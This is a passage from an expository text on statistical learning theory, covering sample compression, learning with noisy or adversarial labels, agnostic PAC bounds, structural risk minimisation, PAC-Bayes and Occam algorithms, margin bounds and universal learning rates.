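The result is a partial converse to the theorem of Littlestone and Warmuth. It shows that a restriction strong enough for learning also allows a modest number of examples to represent the entire sample, however large. It does not improve the guarantees on the number of examples needed for learning, because a scheme of size k gives a sample complexity of roughly k/ε, and with k near d² this is worse than the d/ε that Hanneke's learner already achieves.

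The linear conjecture of Floyd and Warmuth remains open. It holds for several families of classes, including half-spaces and classes that contain the intersection of any two of their members, as the rectangles do. Some classes need at least d examples, and Cai and colleagues report that no class is known to need more if the examples keep their labels. Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Gábor Tardos found a class with d = 2 that needs three examples when the labels are dropped. One plan for a general proof was to place each class inside a larger class that is known to compress well. Work from 2024 showed that for some classes the larger class must have a VC dimension exponential in d.

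A proper scheme must return a rule from the class, as the rectangle scheme does, but the vote in the new scheme may be a rule outside the class. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026), from later the same month, proves that proper schemes always exist, with size exponential in d.

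## Proofs for noisy examples: why a restricted class resists noise

Real training data contains mistakes, and a single wrong label can mean that no rule in the class fits every example. The proofs for clean labels then do not apply. Weaker guarantees still hold, because a class with a low VC dimension cannot closely fit random labels.

### Why a good fit is evidence

Suppose we label 100 points by tossing a coin for each. There are 2^100 possible labellings, or about 1.27 × 10^30. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 of them. The chance that some rule in the class matches all the tosses is therefore less than 1 in 10^24.

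The class is also unlikely to match most of the coin tosses. A given labelling has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of agreeing with at least 75 of 100 tosses. The class can give the 100 points at most 166,751 labellings, so the chance that some rule in it does this well is below 5%. If a learner with this class gets 75 of 100 real examples right, it has probably found a real pattern. A class that shatters the 100 points can fit any labels perfectly, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern.

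*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are too many poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen.

Rademacher complexity measures this kind of luck directly. We label each of m points by a coin toss and find the rule in the class that agrees with the most labels. The Rademacher complexity is this rule's share of agreements minus its share of disagreements, averaged over all possible tosses. It is 1 for a class that shatters the points and 0 for a class with a single rule.

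If a class produces N labellings of the m points, its Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 ln N / m). For d = 3 and 100 points this is 0.49, so the best rule matches at most 74.5% of the random labels on average. For 10,000 points it is 0.072, and the best rule matches at most 53.6%. A more careful argument removes the logarithm of m that comes from N. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives the bound 60√(d/m), which has a large constant but depends only on d/m.

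The second-sample argument connects Rademacher complexity to the generalisation gap. Suppose we pair up the examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into which sample. A rule then has a large gap between its error rates on the two samples only if its mistakes line up with the tosses. On average, the largest generalisation gap in the class is at most the Rademacher complexity. With d = 3 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 7.2 percentage points.

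This argument does not require the labels to be correct or the class to contain the target. It gives uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to true error for every rule in the class at once. The number of examples the learner needs depends on the kind of label noise.

### Labels flipped at random

In the simplest model, each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which must be below 1/2. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections. Some labels are wrong because an inspector occasionally overlooks a smuggler's stash, or someone hides contraband in an innocent traveller's luggage.

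Suppose that a rule errs on a share p of cases. It disagrees with the noisy label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + p(1 − 2η).

The target has a true error of p = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees at least as often. With η = 0.2, a rule with a true error of 0.1 disagrees with 26% of the labels, while the target disagrees with 20%. The learner can therefore look for the rule with the fewest disagreements, as long as it has enough examples to tell 26% from 20%.

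For a class of N rules, Angluin and Laird's proof shows that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where η can be any known upper limit on the noise rate. For the 59,050 conjunctions over ten attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2,900 examples when η = 0 and 8,150 when η = 0.2. At η = 0.4 it gives about 73,400, and as η approaches 1/2 the number grows without limit, because the labels no longer carry any information.

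Even with no noise, the formula gives about twenty times the 140 examples that the proof for clean labels requires. This gap is partly due to a weakness in the proof. Angluin and Laird report that Laird found a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Laird also showed that the classes learnable under this kind of noise are exactly those with a finite VC dimension, which are the same classes that are learnable from clean labels.

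The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with 1/4 as a trial upper bound on η and checks whether some rule disagrees with clearly fewer than a quarter of the examples. If none does, it draws more examples and raises the bound to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time.

### Noise that varies from case to case

Labels are usually wrong more often for some inputs than for others, and then the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be the wrong one. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, where the correct answer is yes for both. Input a makes up 10% of cases and has a wrong label 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule that answers yes only for b disagrees with 47.2%, so more data makes a learner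 that minimises disagreements more likely to choose it.

The trouble comes from the input a, whose label is wrong more often than right. Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec studied a condition, known as Massart noise, that rules this out. The class contains the target, and the probability that a label is flipped may vary between inputs but never exceeds some η below 1/2. The target then gives the more common label for every input, so no rule has fewer expected disagreements with the noisy labels.

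Under this condition the number of examples grows only as 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument, which depends on the variance of the difference between two rules' errors. Suppose a rule differs from the target on a share p of inputs. On all other inputs the two rules are right or wrong together, so those inputs do not affect the comparison.

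Among m examples, about pm fall where the rules differ. On those examples the target leads by at least pm(1 − 2η) on average, with random fluctuations of about √(pm). The lead exceeds the fluctuations once m is larger than about 1/(p(1 − 2η)²). The rule's error exceeds the best rule's by an amount ε, which is at least p(1 − 2η), so the required m is at most of the order of 1/(ε(1 − 2η)). For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples is of the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)), again up to a logarithmic factor.

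### No assumption about the labels

The agnostic model makes no assumptions about the labels. They may be random, and the class may contain no good rule. The learner only has to achieve an error within ε of τ, the error of the best rule in the class.

Uniform convergence is enough for this. If every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, the rule with the lowest training error is at most ε worse than the best rule. For a finite class, this takes 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² examples. Angluin and Laird's formula gives the same number when η = 0, so the agnostic learner of ten-attribute conjunctions also needs about 2,900. An infinite class of VC dimension d takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, but with clean labels the best learners need only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Halving ε therefore doubles the number of examples when the labels are clean and quadruples it in the agnostic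 case.

The difference arises because two rules can now disagree on many inputs and still have almost the same error. Suppose we want to detect an excess error of 0.01. With clean labels, a rule with that error differs from the target on 1% of inputs, and a single example from that 1% rules it out, so about 100 examples are enough. In the agnostic case, two rules might disagree on every input, with one matching the label 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%. The better rule then leads by only 1% of the examples, which does not stand out from random fluctuations until there are about 10,000 examples.

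The proof that no learner can do better in general uses d such comparisons at once. It chooses d points that the class shatters and makes each point's label almost a coin toss, with a slight bias towards yes or no. Because the class allows any combination of biases, the learner must work out each one separately, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples per point.

The cost is lower when the best rule is nearly perfect. Leaving out constants, the best possible number of examples is

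(d + ln(1/δ)) · (τ/ε² + 1/ε).

If ε = 0.01 and the first bracket equals 10, the formula gives 1,000 examples when τ = 0, 2,000 when τ = 0.01 and 21,000 when τ = 0.2. The 1/ε² term dominates only when the best rule's error, τ, is larger than ε, the accuracy we want.

A low training error can show that a problem is of the kind that needs fewer examples. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, consider a neural network with N threshold units and W weights, and do not assume that a target function exists. If the network mislabels at most a fraction ε/2 of at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) training examples, its true error is almost certainly at most ε. For 100 weights, 10 units and ε = 0.1, that is about 258,000 examples. Baum and Haussler say that the constant 32 is certainly too high, and that a rule of thumb of ten examples per weight, 1,000 here, seems to work fairly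 well in practice.

### Whether empirical risk minimisation is optimal

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic case. No learner can improve on this order for the worst value of τ, so ERM long seemed optimal. But with clean labels, where τ = 0, some ERM learners need an extra logarithmic factor that a majority vote can avoid. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that a vote among three consistent rules, each trained on a third of the data, is enough to avoid it.

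Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, examined the values in between. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ, ERM has a true error of at most

τ + O(√(τ(d ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n).

The lower bound for all learners has the same form without the factors ln(1/τ) and ln(n/d). Hanneke and colleagues proved that no proper learner, meaning one that must output a rule from the class, can avoid the ln(1/τ). Over a wide range of τ, there are classes and distributions on which a proper learner's excess error is of order √(τ d ln(1/τ)/n). Apart from constants, this modest penalty multiplies the number of examples needed by ln(1/τ), which is 2.3 at τ = 0.1 and 4.6 at τ = 0.01.

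The hard case has about d/τ points. The correct answer is yes on all of them, but each rule in the class answers no on exactly d. A proper learner, which must output a rule from the class, is therefore wrong on d points and does best to choose the least common ones. With so many points, some will look rare in the sample only by chance. A learner that can output rules from outside the class could avoid this problem by answering yes everywhere.

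Hanneke and colleagues also found a learner, DisagreeingExperts, that removes the ln(1/τ) factor. It looks for two rules that are both close to the best but often disagree. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. This uses up part of each rule's error, so their error on the remaining inputs is lower. The learner sets the disagreements aside and repeats the search on the rest. In the end it uses one rule where all the pairs agree and another where any pair disagrees. If it finds no such pair, the near-best rules are so similar that ERM already does well. Its bound is

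τ + O(√(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + ln⁵(n/d)(d + ln(1/δ))/n),

which is optimal except when τ is very small.

In August 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap. Their learner has an error of at most

τ + 2 × 10⁸ · (√(τ(d + ln(48/δ))/n) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n),

which matches the lower bound for every τ, apart from the constant. It may output rules from outside the class, and it does not need to know τ or δ. The proof considers the best rule for a random half of the sample and how often it errs on the points left out. The VC dimension enters the proof only through the limit on how well the class can match random signs.

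This establishes how the number of examples needed grows, but the bound is far too loose to use on real data. For d = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate falls below 100% only after about two billion examples, even if the best rule makes no errors.

All of these bounds hold for the worst distribution at each sample size. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, instead fixed a distribution and studied how fast ERM's average excess error falls as n grows. For finite classes of at least three rules, it falls exponentially. For infinite classes with finite d, it falls faster than 1/√n, though possibly only slightly faster. If d is infinite, it can fall arbitrarily slowly. The constants depend on the distribution, so these results do not determine how many examples a user should collect.

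### Errors chosen by an adversary

In the malicious model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary supplies any input with any label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class, no learner, however many examples it receives, can guarantee an error below ε if η is at least ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

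The proof constructs two targets that give the learner the same distribution of examples. Suppose rules A and B agree that v is positive, but only A accepts u and only B accepts w. If A is the target, let 10% of the genuine positive examples be u and 90% be v, while the adversary presents w as positive. If B is the target, let 10% be w and 90% be v, while the adversary presents u as positive. When the adversary supplies one example in eleven, the positive examples are 9.1% u, 81.8% v and 9.1% w in both cases. The same construction works for the negative examples. The learner therefore cannot tell which target is true, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of 10%.

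This limit does not depend on the VC dimension d, so a stronger exclusive bias does not raise it, but d affects how many examples a learner needs to tolerate noise close to it. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, every learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 and d = 10 that is 2,000 examples at Δ = 0.01 and 110,000 at Δ = 0.001.

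The limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to learners that give a definite answer for every input. In the example above, a learner that tossed a coin each time u or w came up would be wrong half as often. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomising can halve the error in general. The best error for definite rules is about η/(1 − η), which ERM achieves, while learners that output probabilities can get within ε of half that figure with O(d/ε²) examples. With η = 0.1, the error falls from about 11% to just under 6%. Blanc's learner mixes majority votes of up to seven rules from the class. Mixing single rules would not be enough, even when d = 1.

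A high VC dimension does make some learners more vulnerable to noise. For example, if a learner draws the smallest rectangle around its positive examples, a single false positive far from the others can stretch the rectangle by any amount. Kearns and Li show that a learner that uses only positive examples can tolerate only malicious error rates below ε/(d − 1) when δ is at most 1/d. For conjunctions over ten attributes and ε = 0.1, that limit is about 1.1%.

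The damage also grows with the VC dimension d when the adversary knows which test example the learner must classify and corrupts a fraction η of the training data to cause an error on it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that even the best learner then has excess error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

### What it costs to exclude the target

The error τ of the best rule in the class is the approximation error, which more examples do not reduce. Suppose the points are spread evenly along a line, and the correct answer is yes in the outer thirds and no in the middle third. The class of intervals has d = 2, and its best rule is wrong on a third of the points, so a learner restricted to intervals has an error of at least 1/3. The class of unions of two intervals has d = 4 and contains the correct rule, so a learner using it can make its error as small as required,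 given enough examples.

Excluding the target from the class can also slow learning, even if every label is correct. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that give each input one fixed label but may lie outside the class. Without noise, the learner can safely memorise the label of every input it sees. But if there are many inputs and each is rare, it will hardly ever see the same one twice, and it then can't tell a complicated pattern of labels from random labels.

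The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a line, the number grows with 1/ε², just as with random labels. If K is finite, Ben-David and colleagues prove that about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed d, apart from logarithms, and that some classes need this many. The previous upper bound was K/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower than 1/ε² only when K is less than 1/ε³, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.1.

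### When finding the best rule is hard

ERM requires the learner to find the rule with the fewest disagreements, and Angluin and Laird prove that this is NP-hard even for conjunctions that can require attributes but not forbid them. They turn the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, into labelled examples. Each point becomes an attribute. For each link there is a negative example that lacks only the two attributes at its ends, repeated so often that the best conjunction must reject it by requiring at least one of them. For each attribute there is one positive example that lacks only that attribute, so each attribute the conjunction requires adds one disagreement. The attributes in the conjunction with the fewest disagreements therefore form a smallest cover.

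If the labels are flipped at random, the learner can avoid this search by testing conditions one at a time. Examples that violate a condition of the target are all truly negative, so the share of them labelled positive is the noise rate η. If the condition is not part of the target, some of the examples that violate it may be truly positive, which raises the share. Angluin and Laird's algorithm discards conditions whose share is clearly above η. The same method works for k-CNF formulas, in polynomial time when k is fixed.

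Linear separators show the same contrast. In the plane, lines can label 100 points in at most 9,902 ways, so a computer can try them all. The number of labellings grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and no known efficient method finds the best one in general. In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and independently Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, proved that even when some linear separator classifies 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that classifies 51% correctly is NP-hard. Efficient methods have existed since the 1990s for the case where labels are flipped at random.

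Practical learners such as support vector machines therefore minimise a penalty that is easier to optimise than the number of mistakes. Uniform convergence still limits the gap between the training error and the true error of the separator they find, but it does not guarantee that this separator is close to the best one.

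## Proofs that learning can succeed where the VC dimension is large or infinite

A class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. But PAC learnability requires one sample size to work for every target in the class and every distribution, and the proofs treat all the rules in the class alike. Several theorems drop one of these features, and each must then bound the learner's error with something other than the VC dimension.

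### Nested classes

For each k, the class of rules that answer yes on a union of at most k intervals on a line has VC dimension 2k. If k can be any whole number, the combined class shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite. A learner that only minimises training error over this class will fit every wrong label in its training data.

Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, adds a penalty to the training error. The user arranges the classes in a sequence, H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, where Hₖ has a finite VC dimension dₖ. The user also gives each class a weight w(k), such as 2^(−k), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the penalty for a rule in Hₖ, apart from a constant factor, as

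√((dₖ + ln(1/w(k)) + ln(1/δ))/m).

The learner outputs the rule with the lowest sum of training error and penalty.

The proof applies uniform convergence to each class separately, but allows class k a failure probability of w(k)δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, even for infinitely many classes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every rule in every class differs from its training error by at most the rule's penalty.

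Suppose again that the correct answer is yes in the outer thirds of a line and no in the middle third. The learner has 10,000 examples, 10% of which have randomly flipped labels. With δ = 0.05, weights 2^(−k) and a constant factor of 1, the sums are roughly as follows.

| Intervals allowed | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2.4% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.9% | 13% |
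| 900 | 0% | 49% | 49% |

The learner chooses two intervals, which is the correct number. To fit the noise, it would need about 900, because nearly every wrong label either needs its own interval or splits an existing one.

The number of examples needed now depends on the target, since a target made of 50 intervals carries a larger penalty than one made of two, but it still does not depend on the distribution. Learning theorists call this nonuniform learnability. A class has this property exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, as in the sequence above. The class of all polynomial separators is another example. Sterkenburg proves that minimising training error alone never achieves nonuniform learnability when d is infinite.

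The class of all rules on an infinite domain does not qualify. Suppose a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, …, with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …, together contained every rule. We could then choose disjoint sets of points, the k-th with dₖ + 1 members. Hₖ cannot shatter the k-th set, so no rule in Hₖ produces some labelling of that set. A rule that gives every set its missing labelling belongs to none of the classes, which contradicts the assumption.

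With the larger class, the user can't calculate in advance how many examples to collect, because nobody knows which Hₖ contains the target. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in their textbook, consider PAC learning the only useful definition of learnability. After training, the learner can still compute an upper limit on the true error of the rule it chose.

The order of the classes matters too. Sterkenburg describes a 2022 comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who divided a class into a simple part and a complex part. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed was lower for structural risk minimisation when the target was in the simple part, and lower for plain empirical risk minimisation when it was in the complex part. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude more generally that a preference over a universal class can prevent a poor fit to the training data, but can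 prevent overfitting only if the preference suits the problem.

### A prior over individual rules

Each class in the sequence can contain just one rule. Suppose the rules form a countable list and each rule h has a weight P(h), where the weights again sum to at most 1. These weights are the prior.

For one rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t. The limit is e^(−2mt²) for m examples. If we set this equal to P(h)δ and solve for t, the failure probabilities of all the rules add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the list therefore satisfies

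true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which includes neither the VC dimension nor the size of the class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the prior need not match the learner's preferences or contain any true belief about the problem. The bound holds for any prior the user fixes before seeing the data, though a badly chosen prior makes it loose.

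File sizes provide a convenient prior. Suppose we choose a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another, and give a model whose file is b bits long the weight 2^(−b). This weight is the probability that b fair coin tosses produce the file. A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one valid file, so the weights add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then b ln 2, or about 0.693b.

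For a model that compresses to 8,000 bits, this term is 5,545. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between true and training error is at most

√((5,545 + 3)/100,000) = 0.236,

or about 24 percentage points. The uncompressed model may have billions of parameters, and its class may shatter all 50,000 examples, without any effect on this figure. An ordinary file format, which doesn't meet the condition about beginnings, adds only 2 ln b to the numerator, which is 18 here and changes the result by less than a tenth of a point.

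The bound gives no useful guarantee for a model that memorises random labels. There are 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 examples yes or no, and only a tiny share of them can be reproduced by models with files much shorter than 50,000 bits. A model that fits random labels will therefore almost always need about one bit per example, and at that size the bound limits the gap between training and test error only to 59 points. Coin tossing has an error of 50%, and to guarantee anything better, even a model with no training errors must compress to less than about 36,000 bits.

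David McAllester's PAC-Bayes bounds, developed in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over rules and picks one at random for each prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q, replaces the term ln(1/P(h)). The bound also uses errors averaged over Q and gains a small additional logarithm of m, but otherwise has the same form. If Q puts all its probability on one rule h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)).

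Spreading the probability over many models can tighten the bound. If 2^2,000 different 8,000-bit models fit the data equally well and Q chooses among them evenly, KL(Q‖P) corresponds to 6,000 bits instead of 8,000, and the limit on the gap falls from 24 points to about 20. The prior may also be continuous, as it usually is over the weights of a neural network, where any exact setting has probability zero. Researchers have used this approach to obtain bounds well below 100% for some large networks.

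Wilson concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and that a learner should combine a flexible class with a preference for simple solutions. The bounds do show that a guarantee does not require excluding rules. But a prior's weights sum to at most 1, so in a very large class nearly all rules must have tiny weights and therefore weak guarantees. The designer must still choose which rules to favour, as with exclusion.

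### The theorem about Occam's razor

William of Ockham, a medieval philosopher, gave his name to the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved a theorem about what they called Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, give the definition. If the target has a description of ℓ bits and the learner receives m examples, an Occam algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a rule that fits them all and has a description of at most

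L = ℓ^c · m^α bits,

where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The theorem is that any class with such an algorithm is learnable from a polynomial number of examples.

Fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions have L bits or fewer, so the formula for finite classes requires m ≥ (1/ε)((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)). Because α is less than 1, L grows more slowly than m, so a large enough m always satisfies this condition, much as with Haussler's greedy program. The proof holds even if the whole class has infinite VC dimension.

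The exponents greatly affect the number of examples needed. For a 100-bit target, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner that always finds the shortest consistent rule needs about 730 examples. A learner that may return a rule of up to 100√m bits, where m is the number of examples, needs about 480,000. Blumer and colleagues allowed longer rules because finding the shortest consistent rule is NP-hard for many classes.

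The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that this theorem does not support Occam's razor. The proof depends only on how many rules the learner considers, he pointed out, so a learner that considers an equal number of the most complex rules would have the same guarantee. He called such a learner an "Anti-Occam" algorithm. He also objected that the length of a description depends on the language, so a different language would favour different rules.

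Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined in general, because a class with infinitely many descriptions has no most complex ones. They also point out that the limit of ℓ^c · m^α bits is never below ℓ, so the rules an Occam algorithm considers always include the target. An equally large set chosen another way may leave it out. For example, a learner that considered only rules whose code numbers came from a special series of primes would succeed if the target's number happened to be in that series, but someone would have to know this beforehand. Complexity has a natural minimum, so a learner can start with the simplest rules and raise the limit until it reaches the target.

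In their reply, Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend the usefulness of Occam algorithms but concede Herrmann's main conclusion. They agree that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true, and add that any other ordering with a lowest value could in principle replace length. They call the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor "decorative prose". That seems a fair reading of the proof, which uses short descriptions only because there are few of them. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and note that any prior becomes a preference for short descriptions in a suitable code, so "simple" can stand for any preference.

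Sterkenburg offers a different kind of justification for preferring simplicity, based on what a learner wants to achieve and not on an assumption that the world is simple. A learner who wants training error to be a reliable sign of true error, without committing to a single small class, must accept a somewhat worse fit to the training data in return for simplicity. Simplicity here means low VC dimension, which is a property of classes, not of individual rules, so a class of three very complicated curves counts as simple.

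The guarantee holds only for a sequence of classes chosen before the data arrive. A learner therefore cannot escape the trade-off by taking a rule that fits the data perfectly, putting it in a class of its own and moving that class to the front of the sequence. The theory gives no reason to prefer one sequence over another, and Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantee is relative to this choice.

### Margins and the size of the weights

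The VC dimension depends only on the rules' yes-or-no answers. Many classifiers compute a number and answer according to its sign, but the size of the number is also informative. In a linear classifier, this size gives the margin, the distance between a point and the boundary.

Suppose that d points lie within a distance R of the origin, and that for every labelling some flat boundary through the origin puts each point on its correct side at a distance of at least γ. Write the labels as yᵢ = ±1, the points as xᵢ, and the boundary's direction as a vector w of length 1. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is at least γ for each point. Adding these up gives

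dγ ≤ w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≤ |Σ yᵢxᵢ|.

If the labels come from coin tosses, the average squared length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most dR². At least one labelling therefore has |Σ yᵢxᵢ| ≤ R√d. For that labelling dγ ≤ R√d, and so

d ≤ R²/γ².

For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, at most 100 points can meet the condition, in any number of dimensions. Without the margin requirement, flat boundaries in a million-dimensional space have a VC dimension of 1,000,001. The limit of 100 can be reached in any space with at least 100 dimensions, because 100 points at distance 1 from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other, meet the condition with w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/10.

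The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ generalises this count. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class can shatter when each output must lie at least γ above or below a reference value for that point. For weight vectors of length at most A in a space of D dimensions, *A note on the generalization performance of kernel classifiers with margin* (Evgeniou and Pontil, 1999) gives a bound of the order of min(D, R²A²/γ²) on a closely related measure. This bound stays finite in the infinite-dimensional spaces that support vector machines often use, where the VC dimension is infinite whatever the value of A. Shrinking all the weights changes no answers, so it leaves the VC dimension the same, but it reduces the margins that the class can achieve.

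Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved how this dimension limits the error. The training error must now include every example with a margin below γ, even if its label is right. If D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error exceeds this stricter training error by at most

√((2/m)(D ln(50em/D) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))).

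The theorem holds for any distribution, but it is useful only when most training examples have a large margin. Its constants are also large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the smaller scale γ/16 raises the limit on D from 100 to 25,600, and the bound on the gap drops below 100% only after about 20 million examples. Evgeniou and Pontil say that neither this bound nor their own is tight enough for practical use. Later work improved the form of the bound, and *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives the first bound for linear classifiers that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the share of training points that achieve it, δ and the number of examples.

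Bartlett applied the theorem to neural networks of sigmoid units, whose output varies smoothly between two limits. He assumed that the weights entering each unit have absolute values that add up to at most A. For a network with ℓ layers and n inputs, the gap shrinks, apart from other logarithms, like

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((ln n)/m),

where c is a constant. The number of units does not appear. Baum and Haussler's earlier result required more examples for every added weight, but here a network can grow without limit as long as A stays the same.

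The proof relies on approximating a large network with a small one. Suppose the hidden units' outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of their output weights add up to A = 10. Then some choice of 10,000 hidden units, with repeats allowed and weights equal except for sign, approximates the network's output with a mean squared error of at most 0.01, even if the network has a billion units. The large network is therefore only slightly more flexible than the smaller ones that approximate it.

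Bartlett suggested that this might explain why networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. It also supports early stopping and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. However, the bound grows very quickly with the size of the weights. Doubling A multiplies it by 8 in a two-layer network and by 32,768 in a five-layer one. Since the bound falls only with the square root of m, the two-layer network would need 64 times as many examples to offset this.

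### One fixed distribution

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new point the label of the closest training example. It can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of different points, so the class of rules it can output has infinite VC dimension. Yet Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as examples accumulate, its error approaches a value at most twice the lowest error any rule could achieve.

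With enough examples, the nearest one lies so close to the new point that both have almost the same probability p of a yes label. Their labels are then like two independent tosses of the same biased coin, and nearest neighbour is wrong when they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The best possible rule always gives the more common label, so its error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p = 0.9, nearest neighbour is wrong 18% of the time and the best rule 10%. Since neither p nor 1 − p exceeds 1, 2p(1 − p) is never more than twice the best rule's error.

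In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the error of a nearest-neighbour rule that takes a vote among more and more neighbours as the sample grows approaches the lowest possible value for every distribution. Sterkenburg notes that it can do so arbitrarily slowly. Stone's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because it fixes the distribution before letting the sample grow, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem constructs a new distribution for each sample size.

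Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, made this order of events the basis of a general theory. A learner achieves a universal rate if its expected error falls at that rate for every distribution under which the class contains rules with errors as close to zero as we like. The constants may depend on the distribution. For n examples and any class of at least three rules, the theory allows only three possibilities for the best rate:

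- exponential, like e^(−n)
- linear, like 1/n
- arbitrarily slow

The VC dimension does not determine which rate applies.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Best universal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers, on whole-number inputs | 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | linear |
| Any selection of points from one of infinitely many finite groups | infinite | exponential |
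| The previous two classes combined on separate inputs | infinite | linear |
| All rules on the real line | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

With real thresholds and evenly spread points, the closest of n examples on either side of the threshold are about 1/n away from it, so some uncertainty always remains. With whole numbers, the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the nearest input that can occur on each side of the threshold. The probability that it has missed one of these two inputs falls exponentially with n.

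The third class in the table has groups of 1, 2, 3 and so on points, and each rule answers yes only within a single group. Every group is shattered, and the groups grow without limit, so d is infinite. One possible learner answers yes only at points it has already seen labelled yes. If all ten points of a group are positive and equally likely, the learner's expected error after n examples is 0.9^n, which is 35% after 10 examples and 0.5% after 50. In a group of 1,000 such points, the error is still 90% after 100 examples, but it also falls exponentially. At any given sample size, some group is large enough to keep the error near 100%, so the class is not PAC learnable.

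The choice of learner matters. On the same class, a consistent learner could always predict yes on a large group from which it has seen no examples, even if the correct answer is no everywhere. For some distributions, its error would then fall arbitrarily slowly. Bousquet and colleagues show more generally that empirical risk minimisation does not always reach the best universal rate, although it is close to optimal in the PAC setting with clean labels.

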